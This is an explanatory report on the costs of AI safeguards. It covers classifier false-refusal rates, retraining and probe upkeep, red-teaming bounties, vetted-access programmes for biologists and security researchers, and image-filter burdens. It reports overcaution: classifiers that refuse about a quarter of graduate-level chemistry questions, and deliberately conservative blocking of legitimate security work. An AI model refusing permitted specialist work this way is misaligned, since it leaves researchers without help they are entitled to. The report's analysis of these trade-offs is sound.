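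The 0.073% that Anthropic's 2026 paper gives for the "last generation" comes from another system. Anthropic had rebuilt the old design, with its separate prompt classifier and output detector, and given it rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It set the thresholds so that it would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The most comparable earlier result is therefore the 1.74% for similarly broad rules. The old design had evidently improved a great deal before Anthropic introduced the cascade or the probe.

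Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but 0.05% is only about a third below the rebuilt system's rate. The production system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. The 0.38% counts conversations, while the newer figures count individual queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. The 0.05% includes every query the system flagged, and some were presumably real attempts at misuse, so the system flagged at most 500 harmless queries per million.

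Averages across all users also hide how much the burden falls on specialists. If one request in a thousand is a graduate-level chemistry question and a classifier blocks 26% of those, the overall refusal rate rises by only 0.026 percentage points. A service could therefore report a refusal rate of 0.05% while refusing about a quarter of its graduate-level chemistry questions. The 2026 paper doesn't repeat the graduate-level test, but it reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

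Developers can reduce these errors by spending more on computing. When Anthropic held resistance to jailbreaks constant, larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions. Developers also decide how many errors to accept. For the chemical-weapons version, Anthropic set limits on false refusals, such as a 0.5% increase on one set of conversations, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

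### How quickly can a rule change?

A company can add a name to a blocked list or adjust a classifier's threshold almost immediately. Retraining a classifier takes longer, because the developer has to edit the written rules, generate new examples, train on them and test the result. Anthropic doesn't say how long this takes, but a few days seems realistic because the main model doesn't change. A probe needs more upkeep, because it uses the activations of one model and the developer must train a new probe for each release.

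Testing adds to the cost of each change. Anthropic paid participants $95,000 in its first red-teaming programme and later offered up to $35,000 for a single report.

Refusals can change quickly too. On October 30, 2026, SecureBio told OpenAI that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused one kind of dangerous request. SecureBio received updated versions on November 6. OpenAI may have trained the model further or changed its standing instructions.

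A developer that wants a stricter data filter has to wait for the next training run, because the current model has already learned the material. Anthropic cites this inflexibility as a disadvantage of filtering. Relaxing a filter is easier, since the developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on the missing material, and experiments on filtered models show that this can cost little. But everyone who uses a given copy gets the same knowledge, so a company that wants to lift the filter for one customer has to give that customer a different model or supply the missing texts in the conversation. If the company uses a classifier instead, it can change a setting on the customer's account.

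### Relaxed rules for vetted specialists

Several companies now use this flexibility to give approved biologists and security researchers more help than the public gets. OpenAI offers a separate family of models for biology called GPT-Rosalind. The *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a version released in June that OpenAI trained not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

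OpenAI also chose not to run the automated monitors that can block a dangerous answer in real time. It relies mainly on deciding who gets access. Before approving an organisation, it checks the research purpose, governance and security. Afterwards, it monitors use and can withdraw access.

The programme opened to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains the two current levels of access. "Discovery" is for everyday work, such as analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. "Research" is for frontier biology and requires a further review. On October 30, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety document for its newest model, which only a limited set of Research organisations can use.

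Getting this access takes specialists time and paperwork as well as money. An organisation has to verify itself, explain its research, have an owner or administrator accept the terms, and control which employees use the model. Since October, OpenAI has sponsored access for some academic laboratories, as announced in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, but only those at American universities can apply. A laboratory elsewhere needs an institution with a business agreement, and a biologist who works alone may be unable to get access.

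Security researchers have a similar problem. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 blocks dual-use security work, which could help either an attacker or a defender. It sends blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Built In's *What Is Claude Mythos and Why Is Anthropic Restricting Access?* A researcher whose request is wrongly blocked gets a weaker answer instead of none. In June, an Anthropic product manager said the company was being deliberately conservative and might also send some legitimate security work to another model (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

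Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program relaxes these safeguards for vetted organisations. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, August 2026) says members already had reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models and would later get access to the stronger Mythos class. Axios reports that organisations had earlier spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Such lobbying probably favours large companies with good contacts over the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. Anthropic has since set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source projects.

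Anthropic also lets some customers benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. Its Claude Security product uses the model to scan a customer's own code and lists flaws with suggested fixes. The customer can't ask the model to write an attack, so Anthropic doesn't have to trust the customer as much. The product suits routine defence better than research, where people need to ask questions its designers didn't expect.

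Even with vetting, an approved employee could misuse the model or have their account stolen. Without real-time blocking, the developer might notice only after the model had answered. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that vetting programmes have been evaluated for biological risk less consistently than standard products, and recommends that developers assess them separately.

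### Image services, artists and victims

Comparable cost figures for image services are hard to find. OpenAI's system cards report how many forbidden images its checks catch, but not how much computing the checks use. Even at a hundredth of a cent per image, checking the 4 billion images that people create with its products every week would cost OpenAI $400,000.

Some methods for avoiding copyrighted characters would cost far more. PREGen keeps only one picture in 20, which makes each picture it keeps about 20 times as expensive to generate. Filtering training images also has drawbacks for users, since removing pictures of children made some models worse at drawing playgrounds and changed how they drew mothers.

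If a filter is too weak, artists have to look for copies of their characters and complain about them, as they did under Sora 2's opt-out system. A film studio can pay staff to do this, but an illustrator has to do it unpaid. If a filter is too strict, it may block parodies or stop artists from using the service to draw characters they own.

The heaviest burden falls on people shown in sexual deepfakes, who never chose to use the service. A victim has to discover the picture, report it and keep checking whether it has reappeared. This harm doesn't show up in the company's computing bill or refusal rate, so a company that watches only those two numbers will tend to set its thresholds too leniently unless it faces fines and lawsuits over the pictures it lets through.
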